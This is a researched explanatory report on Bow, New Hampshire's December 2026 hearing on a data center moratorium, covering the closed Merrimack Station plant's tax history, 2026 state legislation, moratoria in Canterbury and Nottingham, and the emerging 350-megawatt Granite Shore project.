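# The December 2026 hearing on a one-year data center moratorium in Bow, New Hampshire

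## Bow, its closed power plant and its property taxes

On December 3, 2026, residents of Bow, New Hampshire, gathered in the high school auditorium to speak for and against a one-year moratorium on large developments that use a lot of resources. The proposal followed news that Granite Shore Power, which owns the town's closed coal plant, had asked for a study of connecting a 350-megawatt project to the grid. A town official confirmed talks with a company about a data center, but nobody had applied to build one when the dispute began.

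Bow has about 8,200 people and lies on the Merrimack River, just south of Concord, the state capital. Its coal plant, Merrimack Station, ran from 1960 to 2025. Much of the case for a data center rests on the hope that something else on the same land could replace the taxes the plant used to pay.

### Data centers, and who decides about them

A data center is a building full of networked computers that store and process data, including for artificial intelligence. The building needs backup power and equipment to cool the computers, which give off a lot of heat. A draft definition from another New Hampshire community, included in the City of Rochester's *City Council Holds Public Hearing to Discuss Data Centers in Rochester*, counts the cooling, generators and energy storage as part of the data center but excludes the server room of an office, school or hospital.

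The largest data centers are called "hyperscale". Rains (2026), in *Possible hyperscale data center eyed for Bow*, used IBM's threshold of more than 100 megawatts. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use or production, and 100 megawatts supply roughly 80,000 homes. At that ratio, a 350-megawatt project would use as much electricity as 280,000 homes, or about three quarters of what the coal plant could produce at full power. Rochester's draft gives no number, only phrases such as "high electrical demand", so the term has no settled legal meaning across towns.

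In a New Hampshire town, an elected select board runs daily affairs, and a planning board reviews development plans and proposes zoning changes. Bow's select board has five members. It appoints the planning board, including one of its own members, according to the Town of Bow's *2024 Town and School Annual Report* (2024). In 2026 that member was Kip McDaniel, who also chaired the select board.

Only the town's voters can adopt a zoning moratorium, not either board acting alone. They act as the town's legislature at town meeting, usually in March. In 2025 Bow's voters cast ballots on March 11 and met in person the next evening. In Nottingham, for example, the planning board voted unanimously for a 12-month moratorium, which then went to residents at a special town meeting, according to NHPR's *Nottingham’s 12-month moratorium on data center construction heads to a town vote* (2026). Bow was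 at an earlier stage in December, when its hearing was about whether voters should consider an ordinance at all, according to Gopalakrishnan's *Bow holds public hearing over data center development pause* (2026). The draft covers "Large Resource Consuming" developments, a phrase that officials still plan to refine, according to WZID's *Public hearing on Data Centers draws supporters from both sides* (2026).

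### Why property tax matters so much

New Hampshire has no general sales tax and no tax on wages, so towns and schools rely heavily on property taxes. The town assesses the value of each property, then sets a rate per $1,000 by dividing the money it has to raise by the total assessed value. Bow's rate was $20 in September 2026, according to the Concord Monitor, so the owner of a house assessed at $400,000 owed $8,000 a year. A large new taxpayer adds to the total, which lowers everyone else's rate if spending stays the same. When a large taxpayer's property loses value, the other taxpayers make up the difference.

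Most of Bow's property tax went to schools in 2020. The parts of that year's rate listed in the Town of Bow's *2020 Town and School Annual Report* (2020) add up to $26.57, including $14.04 for local education and $1.89 for the state's education tax. Police accounted for 74 cents and the fire department for 56 cents.

Tax bills may not have fallen when the rate dropped from $26.57 to $20. The Town of Bow's *2023 Town and School Annual Report* (2023) scheduled a revaluation of all property for 2024–25, and when a town raises all its assessments at once, the rate drops but bills don't necessarily fall. The Town of Bow's *Summary Inventory of Valuation* (2023) listed a net assessed value of $1.32 billion. McDaniel told the Concord Monitor in 2026 that Bow had $2.5 billion of real estate.

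### The fight over what the plant was worth

Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), the utility that later became part of Eversource, opened the plant's first unit in 1960 and its second in 1968. The plant ran around the clock for decades. Rayno (2025), in *Distant Dome*, called it the main reason Bow's property taxes were once much lower than its neighbors'. The town had to buy extra firefighting equipment because of the plant, including costlier ladder trucks, but PSNH's tax payments still kept the rate low. PSNH recovered those payments from its customers, so households elsewhere in New Hampshire helped pay for Bow's schools through their electricity bills.

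The dispute over the plant's value grew partly out of a scrubber, a device that removes mercury from coal emissions. In 2006 the state legislature required PSNH to install one, which cost $422 million and went into full service in 2012. The scrubber was exempt from property tax, but Bow took the investment as evidence that the plant was worth a great deal. The town assessed the property at $159 million for 2012 and 2013. PSNH sued for an abatement, which would reduce the assessment and refund the extra tax.

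The six-day trial was only about the property's value. The property included the two coal units, two 1960s jet-engine turbines kept for emergencies, and PSNH's power lines and substations in town. PSNH's appraiser, John Kelly, valued the station as a plant that a private company would own and run for profit. On that basis, it was losing money. The town objected that a regulated utility could charge its customers for the scrubber and the running costs, and that the plant was also valuable because it shielded those customers from high prices when demand peaked. The town also thought Kelly was wrong to give the turbines almost no value.

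Judge Richard McNamara found Kelly more credible than the town's appraiser, George Sansoucy. In October 2016, McNamara set the plant's value at $66.6 million for 2012 and $67.4 million for 2013, according to *Merrimack Station valuation case to go before Supreme Court* (Andrews, 2017). When the town appealed, the chief justice suggested that such an expensive scrubber must have added to the plant's value. The company's lawyer answered that fracking had made natural gas plentiful after the decision to build the scrubber, and that the market had changed.

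In *Public Service Company of New Hampshire v. Town of Bow*, decided on January 11, 2018, the New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld McNamara's order. Quoting an earlier case, the court acknowledged that fair market value is hard to determine. It held that the trial judge was entitled to decide which appraiser to believe, and that no single method of valuing a utility's property is correct as a matter of law.

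The plant's later sale price gives some support to the lower figure. Eversource had to sell its power plants under the state's deregulation law, and Andrews reported a price of $75 million for Merrimack Station in October 2017. That was four years after the disputed assessments, so it is only a rough guide, but it is less than half of $159 million. David Brooks later reported in the Concord Monitor that the buyer, Granite Shore Power, had paid $175 million for Merrimack Station and several other plants.

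Bow repaid $5.5 million in 2018 for the two years in the lawsuit. The company also had a claim for the years from 2014 to 2018. Select board member Harry Judd pointed out that the same judge would hear a second case, and the town expected legal fees of well over $250,000. In July 2019 the town agreed to pay another $10 million. The two sums total $15.5 million. NHPR's *Bow Loses Supreme Court Appeal Over Value Of Former Eversource Plant* had reported that the ruling might cost at most $14 million.

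The town paid $4.25 million of the settlement in 2019, most of it from money already set aside. It covered the other $5.75 million by lowering taxes on Eversource's remaining property in Bow over several years, finishing in 2024. In its 2023 annual report, the Town of Bow credited its finance director, Geoff Ruggles, with a plan that kept these payments from affecting the municipal part of the tax rate. The operating budget then fell by about 5%, to $11.4 million, according to NH Business Review's *End of Merrimack Station power plant settlement eases Bow’s finances*.

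Some residents still hold the episode against the site. Muriel Orcutt, a longtime Bow resident, told the Concord Monitor that overvaluing property did the town no good when taxpayers later had to pay the money back. The owner of a data center could challenge a high assessment in the same way.

### Did the plant pay 70% of the town's taxes?

According to the same Concord Monitor article, the plant provided roughly 70% of Bow's property tax revenue when PSNH owned it. The article gives no year for this figure, which cannot be right for the last years of PSNH's ownership.

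Bow reports its assessed values to the state every year. Because owners pay at about the same rate, a company's share of the total value roughly indicates its share of the tax. The Town of Bow's *MS 1 Summary Inventory Property Valuation* (2016) and *MS1 Summary Inventory of Property Valuation* (2017) give one figure for everything Eversource owned in town, including power lines. The town's *Summary Inventory of Valuation* (2018), *MS1 Summary of Inventory Property Valuation* (2019) and 2023 summary, all from after the sale, list the plant separately under Granite Shore's name.

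| Year | Property | Assessed value | Share of town's net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | All Eversource property, including the plant | $184.9 million | 16% |
| 2017 | All Eversource property, including the plant | $164.7 million | 14% |
| 2018 | Granite Shore Power | $68.9 million | 6% |
| 2019 | Granite Shore Power | $23.9 million | about 2% |
| 2023 | Granite Shore Power | $8.9 million | 0.7% |

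The 2016 figure is probably too high because it came from Sansoucy, an appraiser whose valuation the court had rejected. The 2018 figure includes $14.2 million covered by a pollution-control exemption. Without that amount, the plant's share was below 5%.

The disputed $159 million does not support the claim either. It would have been 70% of the tax base only if all the taxable property in Bow had been worth about $227 million, and in 2018 the town's residential buildings alone were worth $589 million. Residential land and buildings together made up 71% of taxable value that year.

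The refund provides a separate check on the plant's share of Bow's taxes. Bow had overcharged PSNH by $5.5 million over two years on about $92 million of excess value, which implies a tax rate of around $30 per $1,000 and a full bill of about $4.8 million a year. Brooks gave Bow's 2018 property tax levy as $13.9 million, which looks too low to include all the school taxes. Even against that low figure, the plant's bill at its most inflated would have been about a third of the levy.

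The 70% figure may describe an earlier decade, when the town was smaller and coal was profitable. Rayno's memory of unusually low taxes is consistent with the plant having paid a very large share at some point. But news reports have made similar claims in the present tense. In September 2019, NHPR's *Dozens Arrested At Protest Outside New England's Largest Coal Power Plant* said the plant made up "the bulk" of the town's tax rolls, although its share that year was about 2%. A Concord Monitor report on the closure said Bow still depended on the plant for "a hefty chunk" of its property tax revenue.

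Most of the loss therefore came well before the plant shut. The steepest recorded drop was between 2018 and 2019, while the town was negotiating a new valuation with Granite Shore. At the 2020 tax rate, the plant would have generated roughly $1.4 million a year in taxes on its 2018 taxable value and less than $240,000 on its 2023 value. Eversource's lines and other property, which did not close with the plant, were still worth $66.2 million in 2023, or 5% of the town's total.

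### Closure, and the solar plan

By 2023 the plant was producing power less than 10% of the time, according to NHPR (2023). It relied largely on capacity payments, which power plants earn for guaranteeing they can produce electricity when the region needs it. ISO New England, which operates the six-state grid, awards these payments by auction. Merrimack Station lost an auction for the first time in 2023, with two years of payments still to come. Jim Andrews, Granite Shore's president, had said after the 2020 auction that the plant could continue without capacity payments as a "seasonal peaker", running only when demand was highest.

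The power plant in Bow was the last coal-fired plant operating in New England. Its owner had planned to close it by 2028, but the plant became a financial drain when the payments ended in 2025, and it shut that September.

Granite Shore's executives said at the time that they would convert the site to solar power and batteries. Rains gave the site's size as approximately 400 acres, while the Concord Monitor put the company's land in the area at 343 acres. The larger figure may be a rounded number for the same land, but neither article explains the difference.

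A year after the closure, the company had not built the solar farm. The Monitor wrote that the plan was never carried out, but neither the Monitor nor Rains quoted the company as saying it had abandoned the plan, and a year is not long for a project of that kind. By April 2026, seven months after the plant shut, Granite Shore was also considering a use that would draw power from the grid. Lyn Lull, who lives about a mile from the plant, told the Monitor that a solar farm would be better for the town and the whole area. On the night of the hearing, Heather Johnston stood outside the high school with a sign that read "What happened to the renewable energy park?!?" (Wisniewski, 2026, *NH residents voice mixed feelings on one-year data center moratorium in Bow*).

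## Data center disputes elsewhere in New Hampshire, January to September 2026

In the first months of 2026, New Hampshire lawmakers considered a one-year ban on building data centers, a bill on where towns must allow them, and a package of tax breaks to attract them. None became law, so towns kept their existing zoning powers. By the time the Bow project became public, around the start of September, Canterbury had used those powers to ban data centers and Nottingham was about to vote on a pause.

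### A one-year ban on construction

Peter Schmidt, a Democratic representative from Dover, sponsored HB 1265, which would have stopped anyone from starting to build a data center in New Hampshire for a year while a committee studied the environmental effects. At a hearing on February 11, Schmidt argued that large data centers use too much water and electricity, hum constantly and employ few people once they are running (Rayno, *Lawmakers Want to Ban Data Center Construction for a Year*, 2026). Wendy Thomas, a Merrimack Democrat, testified that a 100,000-square-foot center uses up to five megawatts. If her figure is about right, the project in Bow would draw 70 times as much.

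Carry Spier, a Nashua Democrat, asked whether the bill exempted smaller centers, since the ones already in the state did not cause these problems. Schmidt answered that it dealt with large ones. But the bill's text, in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1265 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), covers any facility with "a large group of networked computer servers" and sets no minimum in megawatts, square feet or dollars. The state's Business and Industry Association reasonably called the definition vague.

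Alex Koutroubas (2026), of the Associated General Contractors of New Hampshire, a builders' group based in Bow, called the ban "the most extreme policy option available". Koutroubas agreed that energy demand, noise and water use needed study, but argued that towns already deal with them when they review a project. Koutroubas also argued that the ban would make developers think the state was "closed for business", which could put off investment in other industrial buildings. Hannah Meiselman wrote in support that a temporary moratorium would give the state time to assess the risks before it allowed large facilities that could strain the grid and natural resources. The state's Rivers Management Advisory Committee (2026) also backed the bill.

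Koutroubas's letter named three other bills that would regulate data centers without a ban, including SB 439 and HB 1739. That part of the argument was already weak because the Senate had removed most of the standards from SB 439 two weeks earlier, and a House committee had voted unanimously against HB 1739. The business association also argued that large data centers were not moving to New Hampshire in any numbers, but by the end of April a developer had approached Nottingham and Granite Shore was considering its project in Bow.

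The committee voted 15–0 against HB 1265 on February 18, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on March 11, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1265* (2026). Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, later promised to propose a statewide moratorium in the next state budget.

### SB 439 and building "by right"

SB 439 was first written to regulate data centers but later became a bill limiting how towns could regulate them. The original, by Senator Debra Altschiller, a Stratham Democrat, let towns permit data centers in commercial and industrial zones on certain conditions. The New Hampshire General Court's *Bill Text* (2026) required a developer to get written confirmation from the electric utility that enough power would be available within two years of construction. If a data center was within 300 feet of a residential district, the noise at the nearest residential lot could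 not exceed the background level by more than 5%. Generators and transformers had to be at least 150 feet from public roads and residential land. Planning boards could add further standards if the town's voters approved.

In January Timothy Lang, a Republican senator, offered an amendment to "rewrite the bill", according to NHPR's *As Nottingham continues to address backlash to data center proposal*. The version that the Senate passed 16–8 on January 29 dropped all these conditions and provided only that data centers "are allowed" in commercial and industrial zones, subject to local land use regulations. Timothy Corwin (2026), of the New Hampshire Planners Association, read this as requiring towns to allow them there. He also objected that the bill confused zoning with the rules for reviewing a project's layout. Under existing law, voters adopt zoning, which controls what people may build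 and where, while the planning board adopts the review rules.

Two Republican representatives, Diane Pauer and Keith Ammon, restricted towns further with *Amendment 2026-1807h to SB439 (2026)* (New Hampshire General Court, 2026), which made data centers "a permitted use by right" in commercial and industrial zones. An owner who builds by right does not need a special exception or conditional use permit, which local boards decide case by case. The amendment also barred towns from adopting or enforcing stricter rules on data centers than on other uses in the same zone, except through "ordinances of general applicability".

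Pauer argued that towns should treat data centers like any other business, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Bill would forbid NH towns from enacting regulations specific to data centers* (2026). Opponents answered that few other businesses use so much power or raise the same questions about water, heat and noise. Eleana Colby, a Democrat from Bow, called the wording "negligent and irresponsible" and warned that, combined with other zoning exemptions, it could put data centers near housing. Colby may have been referring to a 2025 law that requires towns to allow apartment buildings on commercial land. The House committee backed the amended bill 11–9 on May 5, with Republicans for it and Democrats against. The New Hampshire Municipal Association, which lobbies for cities and towns, joined 10 environmental and conservation groups in opposing it, according to NHMA's *Legislative Bulletin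 20* (2026).

On May 14 Ammon moved to table the bill, which would set it aside without a vote on its merits. The House agreed 304–11 without discussion, as Rains reported in *House sets ‘by right’ data center zoning bill aside in decisive vote* (2026). The count is weak evidence of members' views on building by right, because a co-author of the amendment asked for the vote and the bill's opponents welcomed it.

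If the amendment had become law, it would have overridden Canterbury's two-month-old ban in any commercial or industrial zones the town had. It probably would also have prevented Bow from adopting a pause on data centers alone. Bow's later draft covered all "Large Resource Consuming" developments, so it might have counted as an ordinance of general applicability, though a developer could have argued that its real target was data centers.

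### Tax breaks and off-grid power

HB 1739 offered developers money and faster permits in return for commitments on energy. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *HB 1739-FN* (2026), a town could phase in a data center's full property tax over up to 12 years. The developer could also claim a credit against state business taxes. The state's revenue department interpreted the credit as worth up to 20% of construction costs. By that interpretation, a $1 billion project could earn a $200 million credit, which the developer could transfer to another taxpayer. The department could not estimate what this would cost the state.

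In return, the developer had to pay the full direct cost of connecting to the grid and a share of the cost of wider upgrades. It also had to buy or finance enough non-gas electricity to match the data center's yearly use in New Hampshire. State officials and towns would choose industrial and brownfield sites (land that earlier industry may have contaminated) for faster permits. A closed coal plant seems an obvious candidate. The Municipal Association warned that phasing in the property tax would shift the burden onto the town's other taxpayers.

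A House committee voted 18–0 against the bill on February 3, and the House killed it by voice vote on February 19, according to PolicyRisk's *NH HB1739* (2026).

A related law, HB 672, took effect on August 1, 2025, and exempts off-grid electricity suppliers from the state's utility regulations. New England News Collaborative's *New state law could power cryptomining, data centers in New Hampshire* (2025) described it as part of a Republican-backed effort to attract the cryptocurrency industry. A supplier could build a generator next to a data center and sell it power directly. But under the New Hampshire General Court's *Off-Grid Electricity Provider* (2025), the supplier loses its exemption if it connects to the grid, even for backup, or if its equipment crosses a public road. Granite Shore asked to connect its project to the grid, so the law offers the project little benefit as proposed.

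### What towns could already do

After the House tabled SB 439, New Hampshire still had no state law defining data centers or setting rules for them. Altschiller told NHPR that towns had only their existing rules, which were "not a whole lot". Fisher (2026) wrote in *AI Data Center Paused Amid Uproar in Nottingham* that towns could not adopt zoning for data centers until the state passed a law allowing it.

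New Hampshire towns appear to be able to ban data centers through zoning. In July, two planners from the state's Office of Planning and Development gave a training session on how to change local zoning. Hodgetts and McDowell (2026), in *It's Zoning Amendment Time*, listed "prohibiting an emerging use (i.e. data centers)" among the ordinary reasons for an amendment. The session did not have the authority of a court ruling, but Canterbury had already adopted such a ban.

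Some towns may not need an amendment to keep a data center out, because their ordinances list the allowed uses and forbid everything else. The state's planners call this "permissive zoning." Under "prohibitive" zoning, an owner can do anything the ordinance does not forbid. Brendan O'Donnell, who chaired Canterbury's planning board, used "permissive" in the opposite sense when he told the board that the town's zoning let in any project it did not expressly ban. Where an ordinance forbids unlisted uses, a developer would have to show that a data center fits a listed category, or ask for an exception. An express ban makes it much harder to argue that a data center fits.

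### Canterbury's ban

Canterbury has just over 2,000 people, little commercial or industrial land, and not much infrastructure for a large data center. Planning board member Logan Snyder worried about water supplies and wanted the town to be ready anyway, according to the Concord Monitor's *Canterbury voters to consider banning data centers from coming to town* (2026). O'Donnell argued that acting early could spare the town an expensive lawsuit if residents later had to fight a proposal. Two other members, Rich Marcou and Clifton Mathieu, voted against putting the ban on the ballot. They thought it was frivolous and objected that it did not distinguish AI data centers from traditional ones.

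The amendment's text supports their second objection. The definition in the Town of Canterbury's *2026 Warrant Article 4* (2026) has no minimum size, although O'Donnell said the ban was for multi-acre buildings. It covers any building, or part of one, used mainly to store, process or transmit data commercially or for third parties, and lists cryptocurrency mines and server farms as examples. It exempts household servers and equipment that only supports a business's own work on the site. The amendment marks data centers as "Not Allowed in all zones". Voters approved it in March, according to WSHU's *Nottingham residents say they don’t want a data center in town*.

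### Nottingham's moratorium

Nottingham, a town of about 5,200 people, had an actual proposal. Tom Moulton, a Hampton businessman, wanted to explore turning his vacant warehouse on Route 4 into a data center. He had no client to run it and had asked the planning board only for a preliminary consultation, an early and general conversation about procedure. Moulton sounded surprised by the opposition but called the concerns about noise, water and air valid (Rains, 2026, *How a data center proposal ignited opposition in Nottingham and surrounding communities*).

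Many residents worried about water because almost everyone in town relies on a private well. Scott Bryer, a Republican state representative, cited a 2004 consultant's report on a bottling plant planned for the same site. The report concluded that pumping more than 300,000 gallons a day would be unsustainable. An online petition warned of damage to 30 to 40 acres of wetlands and to the Lamprey River. The petition had more than 25,000 signatures by the afternoon of May 27, according to NHPR's *Nottingham data center proposal withdrawn after backlash* (2026). That is almost five times the town's population, so most of the signatures must have come from elsewhere, and the later town vote is a better guide to local opinion.

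Moulton withdrew at about 1:30 that afternoon, hours before the planning board was due to meet, and kept the right to return with a new proposal. Hundreds of people came to protest anyway. A week later the board's chair, Drew Stevens, announced a draft moratorium.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Time since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 29 | Moulton signs the preliminary application | |
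| May 20 | InDepthNH, a news site, reports the proposal | 3 weeks |
| May 27 | Moulton withdraws | 1 week |
| June 3 | Stevens announces a draft 12-month moratorium | 1 week |
| July 1 | The planning board votes unanimously to advance it | 4 weeks |
| September 8 | Voters approve it | about 10 weeks |

Nottingham's lawyer reviewed the draft in June, and the select board had to set a date for the special town meeting. The process took 14 weeks from the announcement. Voters approved the moratorium 1,335 to 143, or by 90%, according to Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers*. One couple at the polls said they vote for opposite parties but agreed on the moratorium.

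Nottingham's ordinance says the pause is meant to protect the health, safety and welfare of residents and neighboring communities, along with the regional watershed. It is also meant to give the town "adequate time to study" how data centers would affect land use, the environment, infrastructure and town finances. On June 3, however, Stevens told residents that the pause would give the board time to change the zoning to prohibit data centers.

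### How a pause differs from a ban

A zoning ban like Canterbury's stays in force until voters repeal it or a state law overrides it. The New Hampshire General Court's *Temporary Moratoria and Limitations on Building Permits* limits a moratorium to one year and allows another only if circumstances have changed. A moratorium is useful mainly because permanent zoning takes longer to adopt, since towns normally change their zoning once a year, at town meeting. Nottingham's planning board set up a subcommittee to write permanent rules for a vote in spring 2027, about six months before a 12-month moratorium adopted in September would expire.

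In August 2026 the City of Rochester considered permanent rules that would bar data centers from every zone except its Recycling Industrial District, where a developer would need a conditional use permit and site plan approval. The city had received no data center proposals.

Residents can also propose a ban. Hodgetts and McDowell explained that 25 registered voters can put a zoning change on the ballot by submitting a petition between 120 and 90 days before town meeting. For a meeting on March 9, 2027, the second Tuesday of the month, that window runs from about November 9 to December 9, 2026. Bow residents who wanted a permanent ban therefore still had a few days after the December 3 hearing to file a petition.

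## The Bow project becomes public, April to September 2026

The first public record of the project dates from April 2026, when New Hampshire lawmakers were still arguing over where towns must allow data centers. The project appears to have gone unreported for more than four months. On August 31, the state's consumer advocate posted on social media about a data center in Bow, and within two days the governor had publicly opposed it.

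### How the news came out

The April record is an agreement between Granite Shore Power and Eversource to study connecting a 350-megawatt project to the grid. It is on file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. The study was meant to identify any "possible adverse impacts" on Eversource's system and the equipment needed to address them. The filing does not describe the project or give its location. The Concord Monitor called it a request to FERC to enter discussions with Eversource. Rains described it as an agreement for a preliminary study, which is probably more accurate, since Eversource calls these documents "Viability Assessment Agreements".

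Donald Kreis, the consumer advocate, runs the state office that represents households in utility matters. His staff had met with employees of Eversource and the state Department of Energy. Kreis wrote on X that an Eversource representative "let slip" there that the company had been talking with a developer about a data center of "up to 200 MW" in Bow. He did not name the developer or the site.

On September 1 a town official, whom the Monitor did not name, confirmed "high-level discussions" with a company about bringing a data center to town. Granite Shore did not respond to the Monitor or to Rains. Officials from Eversource and Bow declined to tell Rains where the data center would go.

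Kip McDaniel, the select board's chair, would neither confirm nor deny that a company was interested, but he talked readily about data centers in general. He told Rains that they "can be valued very highly", which could be "hugely beneficial" in a state that depends on property tax. He described the possible effect on Bow's tax base to the Monitor as "an absolute game changer". He said the town had spent 15 years trying to attract businesses to the areas zoned for them, and that its location suited a data center.

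McDaniel also promised a "very robust planning process" with opportunities for public comment, and said the town should decide on the merits. As a member of the planning board, he would help review any application. That made his early enthusiasm for the tax revenue a little awkward, although he had not endorsed a particular project.

Some politicians thought officials had kept the project quiet. Stefany Shaheen, a Democratic candidate for Congress, complained in her campaign's *Stefany Shaheen Demands Transparency on Bow Data Center Project, Calls for Moratorium* that state and federal agencies, Eversource and Granite Shore had discussed it "without sharing any details". Her complaint was partly fair. The agreement had been public since April, but it did not disclose where the project was or that it might be a data center. Shaheen also called on Kreis, the Department of Energy and the developers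 to publish the site plans and environmental projections. Kreis was an odd target, since his post had brought the matter to public attention and he seems to have learned of the data center from a stray remark.

### What a viability assessment is

A viability assessment is an early look at whether the grid could supply a large new customer, and what that would take. Engineers usually add the new demand to a computer model of the grid and check for overloaded lines and low voltages, including when a line or power plant is out of service. They then work out which upgrades would fix the problems. Eversource offers developers a preliminary engineering review, cost estimates and possible alternatives, according to its web page *Transmission Load Interconnections*. The page lists data centers first among its examples of large loads.

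The power lines at Merrimack Station make the site attractive, but it still might not be able to supply 350 megawatts. The lines used to carry electricity from the coal plant to customers. Now that the plant is closed, power for a data center would have to come from elsewhere, so equipment far from Bow might also need upgrades.

Eversource had little choice about the study. William Hinkle, a spokesman, told the Monitor that the law requires the company to respond to every developer and to provide information or study the effects of large projects. Eversource owns the transmission system, so without this rule it could decide who gets to build by ignoring some developers. Hinkle said the company has no say over whether a project may connect, as long as the developer pays the associated costs and gets the required approvals.

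The agreement therefore doesn't show that Eversource wants a data center in Bow. Hinkle told Rains that the company was "concerned" about what very large loads might do to the grid. The agreement also isn't strong evidence that Granite Shore will build anything. Eversource had received several similar requests in New Hampshire, though Granite Shore's was the largest.

### The studies and permits that would follow

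If Granite Shore went ahead, it would face more detailed grid studies. ISO New England's tariff, which sets the rules for using the regional grid, provides for a system impact study and a facilities study. A system impact study examines how a new connection would affect the grid, and the customer reimburses its cost. A facilities study determines what must be built, how much it will cost and how long it will take. If all goes well, the customer and the utility can then sign a transmission service agreement.

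The exact process for connecting the Bow project to the grid is uncertain. According to Eversource, a large customer's connection may come under either ISO New England's tariff or one of the utility's state tariffs. The rules may also change, because FERC issued an order in 2026 on connecting large loads in New England. The order went to ISO New England and the region's transmission companies, including Eversource's subsidiary PSNH.

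Even with a grid connection, the project would need local, state and federal permits before construction could begin. Bow's planning board would also have to review it, which the Monitor expected to take months. The state and federal permits would depend on the design. Large diesel generators, for example, normally need an air permit.

ISO New England's demand forecast also suggests that the project was at an early stage. The grid operator forecasts the region's electricity demand using information from transmission owners such as Eversource. When Rains asked about Bow, a recent forecast included a possible data center in the Boston and northeastern Massachusetts area but none in New Hampshire. Eversource may not have considered the Bow project likely enough to report, or the forecast may have come too early to include it.

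### What is known about the project

No public document connects the 350-megawatt request, the data center and the old coal plant. The federal filing includes Granite Shore's name but no location. Kreis mentioned a data center in Bow but not Granite Shore, and the town official confirmed talks without identifying the company or the land.

Together, the filing, Kreis's post and the official's confirmation make Merrimack Station by far the most likely site. It is Granite Shore's address in Bow, and the company has hundreds of acres there beside the river, with an existing grid connection. Developers often choose former power plants for these reasons. The filing alone would not be enough to identify the site, because Granite Shore bought several other power plants along with Merrimack Station and could have been asking about one of those.

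WZID's *Granite Shore Power files request with Eversource* used the phrase "believed to be a data center", and the evidence in early September supported little more than that. Some politicians made stronger claims. *With Potential Data Center In Bow, Cinde Warmington Reiterates Calls*, a press release from the campaign of the Democratic candidate for governor, described Bow as "now confirmed as the site", although the official had confirmed only that talks had taken place.

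The project's size is less certain. At 200 megawatts it would still be hyperscale, but it would use only a little over half as much electricity as at 350. The 150-megawatt difference would be enough to power another hyperscale data center.

The difference has several possible explanations. Granite Shore may have asked about the most it could need, including later expansion, while the developer was planning a smaller first stage. The project may have shrunk between April and August. Kreis was also passing on a remark from a meeting, which is weaker evidence than a signed agreement. Eversource had received several requests, so the data center its representative mentioned could be a separate project, but that seems less likely because it would mean two very large projects in or near one small town.

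| Question | What is on record | What is inferred or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Kreis and a town official placed the data center in Bow | Probably the Merrimack Station land |
| Developer | Granite Shore asked for the grid study; the town talked with an unnamed company | Whether Granite Shore would build the project itself or sell or lease the land |
| Tenant | Nothing | Who would use the computers, and for what |
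| Size | 350 MW in the filing; "up to 200 MW" in Kreis's post | Whether both figures describe the same project |
| Power source | A request to connect to the grid | Whether the site would also generate power, and what fuel its backup generators would burn |
| Cooling | Nothing | The Monitor expected the river to supply water, but no design is public |

Shaheen's list of questions covered many of the same gaps. She asked how much power and water the project would use, whether it would rely on diesel generators, and how noisy it would be. She also asked about contamination with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals that towns across the state have found in their water.

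Much was still unclear on December 2, the day before the hearing, when *As Bow considers data center moratorium, what we know (and don't)* (Dario, 2026) referred to a "potential" data center.

### The governor's plan for a pause

Ayotte supported a moratorium before the Bow project became news. Lenahan (2026), in *Ayotte says she now supports a moratorium on data centers*, reported her position on August 21, ten days before Kreis's post. Ayotte had told the Portsmouth Rotary Club that, after learning what a large data center could do to electricity customers, she had concluded that it made no sense to put one in New Hampshire.

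The Bow project seems to have hardened Ayotte's position. On September 1 she told Rains that she would "always advocate for our towns to decide what's best for them", but that there were too many unknowns and the state should have a moratorium for now. The next day she said she would oppose a data center in Bow even if the town wanted one, according to WSHU's *Ayotte opposes potential Bow data center, plans to propose statewide moratorium*. She had not yet spoken to anyone in Bow. Her main objection was the effect on energy prices, which reaches well beyond any one town. This may explain why she was willing to overrule local voters.

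Ayotte planned to put the moratorium in the policy part of her next state budget. She wanted it to last "a period of years" so that the state could study energy, water and noise. But WZID quoted her telling reporters, "I just don't see a place for data centers here in New Hampshire." If that is her settled view, the studies are unlikely to change her mind, and the pause might work more like a ban for as long as she is governor.

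The moratorium could not take effect before July 2027 because the legislature has to pass the budget first. WSHU noted that an executive order could impose a ban sooner.

### What the Democrats offered

Warmington promised to sign an executive order on her first day in office, in January 2027, placing a temporary moratorium on "large-scale" data centers. She said she would use the pause to push for a "Community Bill of Rights" to protect drinking water and make data centers pay their share of costs.

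Warmington's campaign also accused Ayotte of having planned for data centers "all along". The campaign said she had accepted nearly $138,000 from the data center industry, and pointed to a bill she signed in 2025 that would encourage data centers. The bill was apparently HB 672, the law on off-grid power, which would do little to help the Bow project. Ayotte had also supported a moratorium before the Bow news, which makes the accusation less plausible. Warmington had a better case that Ayotte came to the issue late, since the House had already rejected a one-year ban in March.

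Democrats in the legislature announced their own plans on September 2. One bill would stop new data center projects for 24 months, twice as long as the ban the House had rejected. Another would make any data center using at least 30 megawatts pay for the infrastructure and resources it needs, so that other utility customers would not have to, according to the Monitor.

Unlike the earlier ban, the bill on costs would exempt data centers below a 30-megawatt threshold. The Bow project would be far above that threshold at either 200 or 350 megawatts. The bill sets terms for building, so it would also matter after a pause ended.

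Within days of the news, Eleana Colby, a state representative who also sits on Bow's select board, supported a statewide pause "until protections are in place and towns have the tools they need". The board's chair was instead stressing the tax revenue and a decision on the merits.

### Republicans change course

*Politicians Pile On Calls for Moratorium* (Davis, 2026) described how state lawmakers and local officials quickly demanded a pause once the talks in Bow were confirmed. Senate Republicans followed about two weeks later, on September 17, when Senate President Sharon Carson announced that the Senate would explore legislation to keep taxpayers from bearing the costs of data centers. *In policy shift, Republicans say they'll pursue a moratorium* (Matherly, 2026) called this a change of policy. As recently as May, Republicans on a House committee had backed the "by right" bill.

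By late October, early requests for 2027 bills included a statewide moratorium. *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch* (Rains, 2026) reports that lawmakers credited pressure from the public and the governor. Because a request comes before the bill itself, it leaves open which projects a moratorium would cover and whether it would exempt any that had already applied.

### Where the proposals stood in December

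Ayotte won re-election on November 3. The Associated Press called the race at 12:42 the next morning, and at about 1 a.m. she led by roughly 22,000 votes, with 51.1% of the total (Gopalakrishnan, Matherly and Williams, 2026, *Gov. Kelly Ayotte fends off Cinde Warmington, winning reelection*). The result is weak evidence of what voters think of data centers, because both candidates supported a moratorium. It did affect the timing of a moratorium, since Warmington's order could have come about six months before Ayotte's budget.

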